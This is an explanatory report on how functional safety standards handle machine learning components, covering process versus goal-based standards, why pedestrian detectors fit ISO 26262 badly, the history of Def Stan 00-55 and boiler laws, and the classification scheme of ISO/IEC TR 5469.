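# Safety standards for AI in safety-critical systems: timing, gaps and validation against experience

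## What do safety standards do, and why does machine learning fit them badly?

A safety standard is a document that engineers follow and regulators consult when deciding whether a system is safe enough to use. Standards matter most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage the environment. Examples include aircraft, cars, some medical devices and nuclear plants. The main standards for software in these systems assume that programmers write the software as rules. But a growing number of products contain a machine learning (ML) component, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. Committees are now writing standards for such components, but researchers still disagree about how to provide assurance for them, which means giving justified confidence that a system has the properties its makers claim.

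### What a standard is, and how it gains force

According to Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013), a standard sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, is based on consensus, and has the approval of a recognised body. These bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national institutes, and sector organisations such as RTCA, which publishes American aviation standards. Most of the people who draft standards are engineers on loan from companies, consultancies, universities and regulators.

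Most standards are voluntary, as the British Standards Institution explains in *What you need to know about standards and the law*, but a contract can require one, a certificate can depend on one, and a regulation can make one binding by citing it.

Regulators can also give a standard weight by accepting it as a means of compliance, a method of showing that a product meets a legal requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls the standard "an acceptable means, but not the only means", and anyone who chooses it must follow it in full. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European regulator EASA, similarly allows an applicant to propose an alternative, provided that it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA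 approves it for that product. Because equivalence is hard to prove, applicants have a strong reason to use the standard.

British safety regulators judge whether a company has done enough by comparing what it does with established practice, which they call "relevant good practice". Published standards are one source of it. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003), the Health and Safety Executive's (HSE's) guidance to its inspectors, says that companies must apply good practice as a minimum, and that a company that prefers another approach must show that its risks are no greater. HSE warns that following good practice may not be enough where the hazard is high and the circumstances fall partly outside the scope of that practice. Under the EU's "presumption of conformity", authorities presume that a product built to certain standards also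 meets the law.

In each of these arrangements, a voluntary standard becomes the default, and anyone who departs from it bears the burden of proof. An error in the standard then affects everyone who follows it.

### How much agreement stands behind a document

Not every ISO document is an international standard. The joint ISO/IEC rules for technical work set different conditions for four kinds of document (ISO/IEC, 2026). In the table, "participating members" are the national bodies that have committed to participate actively in the committee.

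| Document | What it may contain | Vote needed to publish | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Requirements | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all national votes against | No fixed limit |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Requirements, often on a subject still under development | Two-thirds of participating members' votes | No fixed limit |
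| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Requirements, to meet an urgent market need | Simple majority of participating members' votes | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical Report (TR) | Information only | Simple majority of participating members' votes | No fixed limit |

A committee may publish a Technical Specification (TS) if its draft fails the vote for a full standard, or it may choose a TS from the start. ISO describes the purpose of a TS as immediate use and the collection of feedback. Competing specifications on the same subject may coexist if they do not conflict with an existing International Standard. A Technical Report (TR) cannot contain requirements or recommendations, so there is nothing in it for a manufacturer to comply with.

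The difference matters for ML because much of the current material ranks below a full International Standard. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, is a technical report, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, is a publicly available specification. Final approval of all four kinds of document also depends on a vote. A large majority is evidence that experts agree, which is weaker than evidence that systems built to the document are safer.

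### Integrity levels, processes and safety cases

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical device software, and DO-178C covers airborne software. RTCA traces DO-178C back to a first version from 1981 on its page *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*.

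All four standards grade their requirements by what could go wrong. ISO 26262 uses the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A, with the lightest requirements, to D, with the strictest. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers set the ASIL by combining how often the vehicle will be in the dangerous situation, how well the driver could still control it, and how severe the harm would be. DO-178C sets its levels by the consequences of failure alone, and level A, the strictest, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

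A higher level requires more work, and the work must be more thorough. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 software methods in ISO 26262, including coding rules, design reviews and several kinds of test, which the standard recommends more strongly at higher ASILs. They summarise the reasoning as the principle that if software is developed with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from its failures will be acceptably low, which means developers do not have to measure its error rate.

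A process-based standard, such as DO-178C, prescribes activities to carry out. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA observe that none of DO-178C's requirements directly measures the software's contribution to safety, and they make the same point about most such standards in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*. DO-178C also takes the software's requirements as given. Its activities are meant to show that the program meets those requirements, and another process has to make sure that the requirements are safe.

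A goal-based standard states outcomes and leaves the developer to show that the system achieves them. The FAA has suggested a similar approach for aviation, called Overarching Properties. The developer would have to show that the intended behaviour is right, that the implementation matches it, and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) thought the idea might suit ML better than DO-178C does. But they noted that it is harder to enforce without a clear checklist, and that few had adopted it.

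Either kind of standard may require developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. ISO 26262 requires one, even though it is largely process-based. The argument in its safety case depends on how well developers link each hazard to a safety goal, each goal to detailed requirements, and each requirement to test results.

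### A pedestrian detector, step by step

Consider a car that brakes by itself when a camera and a neural network detect a person in the road. (A neural network is a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units; training adjusts the numerical weights that connect them, often many millions.)

Under ISO 26262, engineers start by listing the vehicle's hazards, such as failing to brake for someone crossing or braking hard for nothing with a lorry close behind. They give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), set a safety goal for it, and break the goal down into functional, technical and finally software requirements. The software work then follows a "V". Engineers work down the left side by refining the requirements into a design and then code, checking each step against the one before. They then work up the right side by testing the result against each layer of the design.

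ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a network that runs exactly as built and does not recognise a man in a wheelchair has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from the intended function. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a published safety case for a pedestrian braking system that builds on ISO 21448. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Pavlitska and colleagues (2026) checked the relevant standards against five known weaknesses of deep networks, including poor generalisation and lack of robustness. They found that ISO 21448 addressed some of the five and ISO 26262 addressed none.

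The serious trouble starts with the specification, because the software requirement has to state what a pedestrian is. Salay and Czarnecki argue that rules can only partly define human categories like this one, and that people also need examples. Engineers report the same difficulty. One interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) had high-level metrics for safety and comfort, but called them "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification". More diligence would not close this gap. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, the consultancy Adelard points out that if anyone could state the right output for every input, they could probably program the function without AI.

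So the training data serves as the specification, but it is a poor one. A written requirement covers every case that fits its terms, while a data set covers only the cases in it, and dangerous cases are often rare. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from ISO 21448 in which a detector ignores a skateboarder because skateboarders move faster than the walkers in the training data. No engineer decided that the car should ignore people moving faster than walking pace, and the rule wasn't written in any document where a reviewer could have found it.

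In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A neural network has weights instead, and nobody can say which weights implement which requirement. Some tools highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output, and one team used such a tool to find that a steering network had learned to respond to lanes, road edges and parked cars. But *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) cautions that no one has shown these explanations to be complete, and that developers use them mainly to improve networks and seldom to support a safety assessment.

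Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 would remain usable for software that has no specification or that people can't read. They gave a "highly recommended" method twice the weight of a "recommended" one. If the software is readable but has no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. If it has a full specification but is unreadable, 97 per cent of the testing methods remain but only 26 per cent of the verification methods. A pedestrian detector has both problems, so on their figures it keeps at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods. The scores depend on their judgement of each method, but that judgement would have to be very different for the standard's process to be adequate.

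**Code coverage.** Standards require developers to show that their tests have exercised every statement and branch of a program and, at the highest levels, every condition that can change a decision. This is informative for hand-written code, where a branch usually represents a choice the programmer made. A neural network's code consists largely of the same few loops of multiplication and addition, and a single photograph of an empty road will run nearly all of it. A developer could therefore report almost complete coverage without testing the network on any images of people. Swedish automotive experts in workshops held by Borg and colleagues confirmed that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. Some older checks are still useful. Static analysis, for example, can prove that the code will not crash, as Adelard notes, but code that does not crash can still fail to detect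 a child.

**Test results.** What remains is to show the network many labelled images and count its mistakes. The French-Canadian research project DEEL set out the difficulty in its *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). The error on a data set is only an estimate of the error on the road, and it is a good one only if the road delivers images from the same distribution as the data. Even then, the classical guarantee is weak. It states that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the operational error exceeds the training error by no more than δ, where

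δ ≤ C₁√(VC/N) + C₂√(log(1/ε)/N).

Here N is the number of training samples, VC measures how flexible the model is, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For a network with a VC of 100,000 and a δ of one in 100,000, N is about 10¹⁵. A million cameras recording at thirty frames a second would take roughly a year to produce that many frames, and consecutive frames are not independent samples. The white paper described this approach as theoretically correct but practically intractable, though researchers have since proved tighter bounds for some cases.

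Safety engineers count failures per hour, so an error rate per image also has to be converted before it can serve as a safety figure. The white paper gives the example of a detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, with one obstacle a minute, it fails 0.06 times an hour, or once every 17 hours. In the country, with one obstacle an hour, it fails once in a thousand hours. A missed obstacle need not mean a crash. Averages also hide differences between conditions. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) cites work showing that distance, occlusion, crowding and poor visibility systematically cause errors in pedestrian detectors. One engineer in the interview study answered that several algorithms run in parallel and are very unlikely to all miss the same person. That helps to the extent that they fail independently, but fog can impair every camera on the car at once.

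**Changes.** A programmer can fix a fault in ordinary code by editing a few lines and retesting the parts that the edit affected. To fix the skateboarder problem in a network, the team has to add pictures of skateboarders and retrain, which can alter any weight. Adelard stresses that this change affects behaviour on all inputs, including those that the old version handled correctly, and that predicting the effect is infeasible for all but the simplest models. The team therefore has to rerun every test. If it keeps adjusting the network against the same tests, it also risks fitting the network to them, and the results become less informative each time.

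### Stretch the old standards, write new ones, or wait

Standards bodies can respond by extending existing standards. Salay and Czarnecki tried this for the software part of ISO 26262, keeping the requirements that still made sense and adding others on data sets and partial specifications. In aviation, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have shown ML to be compatible with the conventional process up to level C for selected uses, such as reading runway signs. This finding does not extend to levels A and B, where failures do the most harm, and the same paper cites a review which found that no single method suffices at all levels. Aviation committees began with AIR6988, which lists the gaps in existing standards.

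A committee can also write a new standard, as the car industry did with ISO/PAS 8800. But Adelard warns that any attempt to define good practice for AI development may very quickly go out of date. Once regulators treat a standard as good practice, companies must follow it, even if its methods have come to look wrong. The committee can avoid this by waiting, but manufacturers may not wait, and a regulator with no standard has to judge each product from scratch.

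According to a note to the official definition of a standard, standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". For machine-learning systems such as pedestrian detectors, it is still unclear how far those results have been consolidated, and what the drawbacks of publishing a standard before then would be.

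## When is a standard premature, and what harm does it do?

A standard is premature if it sets requirements before anyone has evidence that meeting them gives the intended safety. This can happen with old technologies as well as new ones, so asking what the standards committee does not yet know is more useful than asking how young the field is.

### What a requirement needs

Suppose a committee wants to add the clause "The developer shall use representative training data" for the pedestrian detector described above. Few engineers would object, and Braband and Schäbe (2020) ask for the same thing in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*.

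The clause would still be hard to apply, because engineers do not agree on what "representative" means. It could mean that the data match ordinary driving or that they contain enough of the rare situations in which people get hurt, and a data set could meet one definition without meeting the other.

The committee also needs to know how the activity affects safety, such as how many fewer people cars will hit if developers make their data more representative. Conventional software has the same problem. IEC 61508, like DO-178C, mostly regulates the development process, and Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, complains that nobody has reliably demonstrated a causal connection between process and product quality. Quality also depends on how well people carry out the process.

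An assessor also has to be able to tell whether a developer has complied. For the most critical software, IEC 61508 highly recommends "formal methods", which are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving things about it. There are hundreds of them. Ladkin imagines a summer intern who, for course credit, uses a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements. It is unclear whether this counts as using formal methods. The company could claim compliance even if she wrote the requirements down wrongly or checked a design that the team later changed.

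Finally, experience of use reveals problems that nobody on the committee thought of. *Safety Management* (1991), an article in the *Journal of Naval Engineering*, observed that safety rules had evolved reactively and had matured where design practice was fairly stable. For a new technology, the committee has to use its judgement instead of experience.

Few standards have all of this for every clause, so prematurity is a matter of degree. It can also vary within one document, since a committee may know enough to define "training data" long before it knows enough to set a maximum error rate.

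### How the harm comes about

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the computer takes the majority answer. Hardware engineers had long used voting between identical parts to cope with random failures, but programs fail because of design errors, and several teams may make the same error. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson discussed the method in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a paper from the early 1990s that appears in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Experiments had cast doubt on the assumption that the versions fail independently, yet most computerised airliners used the method, and government agencies had certified systems on the basis of it. The engineer who trusted several pedestrian-detection algorithms not to miss the same person made a similar assumption.

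A standard makes such a practice harder to replace. Companies buy tools and train staff for it, and anyone who wants to do something else has to prove that their alternative is equivalent. If everyone complies, there are also no non-compliant products to compare against.

A certificate based on a premature standard may give false confidence. It records that a developer carried out certain activities, but a buyer is likely to take it as evidence that the product is safe. Leveson calls a version of this error "proof by definition". If engineers define fault tolerance as redundancy, any system with a backup component counts as fault-tolerant. She also warns that a standard can shift responsibility from manufacturers to government agencies, which have much less direct control over the product, and that manufacturers may feel no duty to do more than the standard requires.

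A premature standard can also discourage better methods. Leveson writes that the prevailing definition of safety in the nuclear industry was the reliability of the protection system. Under a standard based on that definition, a designer trying to reduce a fire risk would get credit for a more reliable sprinkler but not for replacing the flammable material.

When experts disagree, the wording they can all accept is often vague. Ladkin suggests that one could see IEC 61508 as a triumph of consensus-building, or as an example of what happens when people who agree on little standardise by consensus. Companies with a financial interest may also dominate the drafting, which Leveson expected to produce diluted requirements or techniques with more commercial than technical value. If no standard has strong evidence behind it, none can displace the others, so weak standards multiply and a company can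 choose the least demanding.

All of these mechanisms are plausible, but it takes actual cases to show how much damage they do.

### Defence Standard 00-55

Britain's Ministry of Defence began work on rules for safety-critical software in the early 1980s. According to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, a history of two of its standards, the 1989 draft was controversial, largely because it gave formal methods a central role. A defence minister told Parliament that consultation would settle how far these methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 11 April 1989). Later that month, an MP asked why the Ministry was writing its own standard when an international one was on the way (Hansard, 28 April 1989). The minister had already said that officials were working with the British representatives on the IEC group so that the British and international standards would have as much in common as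 possible.

The Ministry of Defence issued 00-55 as an interim standard in April 1991. The standard (*Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment Part 1*, 1991) applied to all defence software designated safety-critical, but it did not deal with the safety of the whole system. Bradley noted in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* (1993) that the standard made formal methods mandatory in a large and influential part of British industry.

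In *Formal methods use and relevance for the development of safety*, Barroca and McDermid report that some critics saw little use in formal methods, while others thought the expense severely limited them. Leveson had a more basic concern, that hardly anyone had tested the hypotheses behind the methods. She asked whether engineers who used them made fewer errors or only different ones, whether the programs were safer, and how much training people needed. She argued that researchers would have to run experiments to answer these questions, because people have to apply the methods and mathematics could not show how well they would do so.

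The second issue of the Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) replaced "safety critical" in the title with "safety related". The contents list in *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT1)/2(1997)* (1997) also shows a section on software of differing integrity levels. The second issue kept formal methods. Escher Technologies, a software company, describes it as calling for formal specification and design alongside static analysis and testing.

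In April 2005 the Ministry declared 00-55 obsolete and expected a companion standard, 00-56, to fill the gap. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* (Menon, Hawkins and colleagues) explains that 00-56, which was goal-based, required a safety case, and introduces a separate guide to help software developers comply. But Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, reports that usable guidance on software had proved "elusive" despite several attempts. 00-55 remained one of the most downloaded defence standards, and the Ministry needed clarity and consistency in its purchasing and decided to bring it back.

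On the evidence of the early 1990s, 00-55 was premature, because it required a method whose effect on safety nobody had measured. However, *The Use of Formal Methods*, a later version of Ladkin's argument, lists 26 tasks for which formal methods are mature enough for industrial use, such as proving that source code fulfils a design specification. An assessor can check whether a developer has done one of these tasks much more easily than whether they have followed a general instruction to use formal methods. The history of the standard's successive issues is evidence of how people received it, but not of whether British defence software became safer.

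### Exploding boilers

Leveson's main comparison was with steam power. James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and boilers exploded, especially on steamboats.

Engineers responded with safety valves and with lead plugs that were supposed to melt if a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Nobody properly understood what happened inside a boiler. The designers had also assumed that operators would be careful, but many had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices.

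Governments were slow to act. A British parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections after 1817, without result. In the United States, the Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Both countries passed laws requiring compensation for the families of passengers killed through neglect. These laws set no inspection criteria or qualifications for engineers, and did not reduce the number of explosions.

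The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years studying boiler explosions, using the US government's first research grant for technology. Its reports exposed errors in popular theories and offered guidelines for building safer boilers. In 1852 Congress finally passed a law that reduced steamboat accidents. It did not cover locomotives or stationary boilers, and accidents with those continued.

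This history is often read as a warning against delay, and the death toll supports that reading. It also shows that the delay should have been used to learn enough about why boilers burst to choose useful rules. The compensation laws had no technical content and did not work, while the 1852 law followed years of experiments and did. Congress acted on that knowledge without waiting for a complete theory. By Leveson's account, engineers did not understand the dynamics of steam generation until well after the middle of the century.

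By 1905, after Britain had begun to enforce high standards, boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States. These figures are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country, though the numbers would have to differ greatly to explain a 27-fold gap. British regulation of electricity was less well regarded. Critics blamed it for the slow spread of high-voltage supply, particularly the insulation rules, which were stricter than necessary. Many British engineers accepted the extra cost because they thought the rules reduced fires and injuries.

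### One line in IEC 61508-3

The software part of IEC 61508 contains tables that grade techniques for four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The software architecture table in a draft from IEC (1997) lists "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" as neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended ("NR") at SIL 2 to 4. The 2010 edition kept the line, and *AI at work* (2021) quotes the wording for SIL 1 as "neither recommended nor not recommended".

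Braband and Schäbe quote another part of the standard to explain what the committee meant by AI. The passage concerns systems that forecast and correct faults or support maintenance, using rules that engineers could derive from the specification and check against it. That sounds much more like a rule-based program than a neural network, and the passage even describes this kind of support as very efficient. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the warning is about a control system that reacts to its own faults in unpredictable ways. A network that detects pedestrians is performing its normal function, not correcting a fault. They propose to treat its errors as random failures, which would count toward the rate of dangerous failures that the SIL allows.

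Other readers interpreted the entry more broadly. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) cites it and argues that functional safety standards disallow or strongly prohibit several basic features of statistical ML, including probabilistic behaviour. In *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices also read the entry as advice against AI above SIL 1. He then noticed that AI seemed widespread in new cars but could find no mention of it in ISO 26262.

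So the entry did not keep neural networks off the road. It may have discouraged their use in factories, but that is hard to establish because projects that nobody started leave few records. It also didn't help assessors judge ML components, since IEC 61508 did not consider learning systems. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that the standard's basic approach, in which the SIL determines the list of measures, can hardly work for ML. The paper proposes that developers argue case by case that their chosen measures are sufficient.

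The railway software standard EN 50716 has a similar entry, which explicitly includes machine learning and has also caused confusion. In April 2026 a European committee circulated a draft amendment, *Railway Applications*, to clarify it. The draft explains that the table covers software that runs in the railway system and does not directly apply to support tools, such as AI that helps engineers write code. The committee kept the restriction because it considered AI standards for safety-critical uses too immature to justify loosening it. It also gave technical reasons, including that developers cannot yet be confident of having sufficiently complete training data or of verifying the trained software. A later committee can check whether those reasons still hold, which is difficult with a bare "NR".

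### The case for writing early

Watt's caution did not stop high-pressure steam, because other people were willing to build it, and the same is true of ML. If manufacturers will sell a product anyway, the alternative to an imperfect standard may be no common requirements.

Without a standard, somebody still has to assess the product. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from a British engineering institution, acknowledges that there are no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI. Developers can instead argue for safety from first principles, and the IET advises precaution if the consequences could be severe. This is demanding for assessors, and two of them may require quite different evidence for the same product. Outsiders may never find out what either accepted, whereas they can at least criticise the mistakes in a published standard.

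People under pressure may not go back to first principles. Many engineers went on using 00-55 after the Ministry of Defence withdrew it. If a regulator declines to write a new standard, engineers may therefore keep using the old one, whether or not it fits.

Agreeing on vocabulary early is particularly easy and useful. Much of the argument about the IEC 61508 entry arose because engineers reading it decades later understood "artificial intelligence" differently from the people who drafted it. Defining terms would have helped, and nobody would have needed to know how to make a neural network safe to do it.

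Someone has to run experiments, as the Franklin Institute did, or collect accident reports, because waiting alone does not produce evidence. An early standard can help by getting developers to try a method and keep comparable records. SHOLIS, a shipboard system that advises crews on helicopter operations, was the first system whose developers tried to meet all the requirements of the interim 00-55, and it gave engineers a real project to learn from. The law can also require learning directly. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882*, in the Irish Statute Book, provided for inquiries into explosions throughout the United Kingdom, which Parliament could do without knowing how thick a boiler plate should be.

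These arguments seem strong for definitions, record-keeping, incident reporting and a duty to present a safety case. They are much weaker for mandatory techniques and numerical thresholds, where a mistake gets built into products. Leveson preferred flexible standards that state general criteria for an acceptable method and leave the choice of method to competent engineers. But engineers then want to know what will satisfy the criteria, as 00-56 showed, and if nobody knows, the assessor has to decide.

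### What can committees standardise now?

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, asking what committees should standardise for advanced AI, and when. Their case study was fairness in large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that powers chatbots.

Researchers have well-developed ways to measure and reduce bias in older AI systems that sort people into categories, such as job applicants to interview or reject. They can rebalance the data, change the training or correct the outputs. Many existing standards assume this kind of system, but an LLM produces text and has many uses, so there may be no single set of decisions to count. Experts also disagree about what fairness requires. One interviewee pointed out that an American rule of thumb, which treats it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's, would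 be illegal to apply in Britain.

ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write, and developers may update a model many times in that period. Interviewees warned that a certificate for an LLM could lose its value soon after it was issued. They also felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents from standards bodies, industry groups and government institutes. Efforts to include more people had slowed drafting further, because newcomers reopened questions that others had nearly settled.

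Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, and on higher-level process and management standards. They think faster organisations, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia, should write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems, including how to test the newest models, and that the standards bodies should work with these organisations instead of competing with them.

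The division is sensible, but it only partly applies to safety-critical systems. Roberts and Ziosi do not present their case as representative of all AI governance, and fairness involves disputes about values that hardly arise over whether a car should stop for a child. The preference for process standards also has a drawback. They contain little about any particular technique, which is why they age slowly, but also why a company can follow one and still build a dangerous product. An assessor of a pedestrian detector most needs the tests on the leading edge. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, still considered it an open question how to verify and validate ML in safety-critical applications.

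### Provisional documents

One compromise is to publish early but label the document provisional and set a review date. A Publicly Available Specification already works roughly like this, since it has a limited lifespan.

A provisional standard can be as binding as a final one. The first issue of 00-55 was an interim standard, yet it made formal methods mandatory for a class of defence software and stayed in place for more than six years. The possibility that the customer may change the rules later makes little difference to a supplier who wants the contract.

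A review also does not guarantee that anyone will examine the evidence. The Ministry of Defence published 00-56 as an interim standard in December 2004 and made it permanent in June 2007. The revision note in the ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) states that the purpose was to update the content for clarity and remove the interim tag, and does not mention any results from use. The line on AI in IEC 61508-3 kept the same grades from the 1997 draft to the 2010 edition, although the technology called AI had changed a great deal.

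Developing standards faster also has drawbacks. Roberts and Ziosi note that ISO's faster procedures are still slow compared with AI development, and that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

Review dates would do more good if committees decided in advance what they wanted to learn. A committee could ask developers to report how they interpreted the clause on representative data, which kinds of pedestrian their detectors missed in service, and how far the vehicles had driven. It could also state what results would lead it to keep, change or drop the clause. Companies may be reluctant to share this data, so a regulator might have to require them to.

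The committee also needs to plan for the document's expiry. If it withdraws a specification without a usable replacement, engineers will probably keep using the expired text, as they did with 00-55.

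## What do the general standards on AI and safety cover, and what do they leave out?

ISO/PAS 8800 covers only road vehicles, so a developer who wants to put machine learning into a lift or a chemical plant has to rely on documents written for every industry. The main one so far is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published on 8 January 2024. India adopted it unchanged, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) has the same text. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, but it includes a scheme for sorting AI components that the committee revising IEC 61508 has since taken up.

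### Classes of technology and levels of use

The scheme combines two scales. One is the class of the technology, which depends on how far engineers can assure it by known methods. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. Nobody knows of such methods for Class III.

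One product can contain components of different classes. A neural network runs on software libraries that a reviewer can check like any other code, so the libraries are Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. A trained model can also be Class I if engineers can analyse its parameters and confirm what it has learned. A new verification method could move an unchanged component from Class III to Class II.

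The other scale, the usage level, depends on what the AI does. The examples in the right-hand column are about AI that handles alarms in a chemical plant.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | Shuts the reactor down |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions automatically | Reports that a sensor in the shutdown system may be faulty |
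| B1 | Used only to develop a safety system that can make decisions automatically | Helps engineers choose the pressure that triggers a shutdown |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety system that cannot make decisions automatically | Helps engineers design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Ranks alarms for the operators |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Sorts last month's alarms for a report |

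Existing methods are enough for Class I technology at every level. They are also enough for any class at level D, where the main task is to show that the AI is separate. For Class II technology at levels A1 to C, the developer needs what TR 5469 calls an "appropriate set of requirements", assembled from existing standards and the methods surveyed in TR 5469. No suitable methods are known for Class III technology at those levels. The model can learn in service only at level D. At the other levels, developers have to train it before deployment and then freeze it.

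### An alarm filter is given control

Suppose the plant's operators get so many alarms during an upset that they cannot read them all. The company trains a neural network on years of alarm logs to rank the alarms and hide those that look redundant. A separate shutdown system, with its own pressure sensor and no AI, stops the reactor if the pressure gets too high.

Although the filter has no connection to the shutdown system, hiding an important alarm would make the operators react late, and the shutdown system would have to act more often. TR 5469 gives a change in how often a safety system has to act as its example of level C, so the filter probably belongs there rather than at level D. It could even be at level A1 if the plant's safety analysis relies on operators responding to a particular alarm, because hiding that alarm is an automatic decision.

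The developer then has to settle the class. Nobody can interpret the network's weights, so it is not Class I. To show that it is Class II, the developer lists the properties the network needs, such as robustness to small changes in its input, and looks for methods that address each one. The report does this for a car's camera network and a warehouse robot's protective stop, and puts both in Class II at level A1. In the car example, one property is "specifiability", which includes how to specify what a pedestrian looks like. For specifying the data set, the report lists manual curation and active learning, in which the model helps to choose the examples that people label. An assessor could reasonably doubt that these methods solve the problem. Whether a network is Class II or Class III determines whether the project can go ahead, and that classification depends heavily on how optimistic the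 developer is about the available methods.

After a good year, the company lets the filter reduce the flow of chemicals into the reactor when it predicts trouble. This gives the filter control over the ordinary process only. It can stay at level C as long as the shutdown system remains separate. However, the company has to redo its hazard analysis, because the filter can now cause upsets as well as hide them.

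Later, managers connect the filter to the shutdown valve and remove the old pressure trip, which had stopped production too often. The filter is now at level A1. But the report's table has the same entry for Class II technology at levels A1 and C, and a footnote leaves the developer to work out the appropriate requirements for each level. The scheme reflects the change in the filter's role but doesn't specify how much more evidence the company now needs.

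The report's advice on architecture is more helpful here. It suggests pairing the AI with a simpler backup or limiting its outputs to a safe range. The old pressure trip was a backup of this kind. The report also warns that limits can be so tight that the AI ends up imitating the limiter, which leaves little reason to use the AI.

### The successors in December 2026

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. The proposal, published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), argues that the general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that developers are meant to use the requirements together with existing functional safety standards.

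ISO/IEC registered the first part of TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, as a project in May 2024. The latest public step came on 11 April 2026, when the comment period on a committee draft of the examples ended. A Technical Specification, unlike a Technical Report, can contain requirements, so TS 22440 will carry more weight than TR 5469 once it is published, but developers should treat it as a draft for now.

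The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) records that voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 and still lists the new edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and the 2010 edition remains current until the new one is published.

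The new edition adopts the three classes as "software technology classes", a term IEC lists among the new definitions in Part 4. The draft scope that BSI released for comment covers Class I software, and covers Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It excludes Class III software but allows integrity levels for the hardware that runs it. If the final text keeps this wording and is published before TS 22440, the developer of the alarm filter will have a new edition of IEC 61508 that depends on an unfinished document.

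IEC 61508-3 has an old line that recommends against AI for fault correction, and it is unclear what will happen to it. TR 5469 notes that the line was under review, but IEC does not list it among the significant changes to Part 3.

Individual industries have meanwhile worked on their own documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 for vehicles and the ED-324/ARP6983 project in aviation. Some of this separate work is justified because cars and aircraft have different hazards, but questions such as how to detect unfamiliar inputs are largely the same for both.

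### A certificate for the organisation

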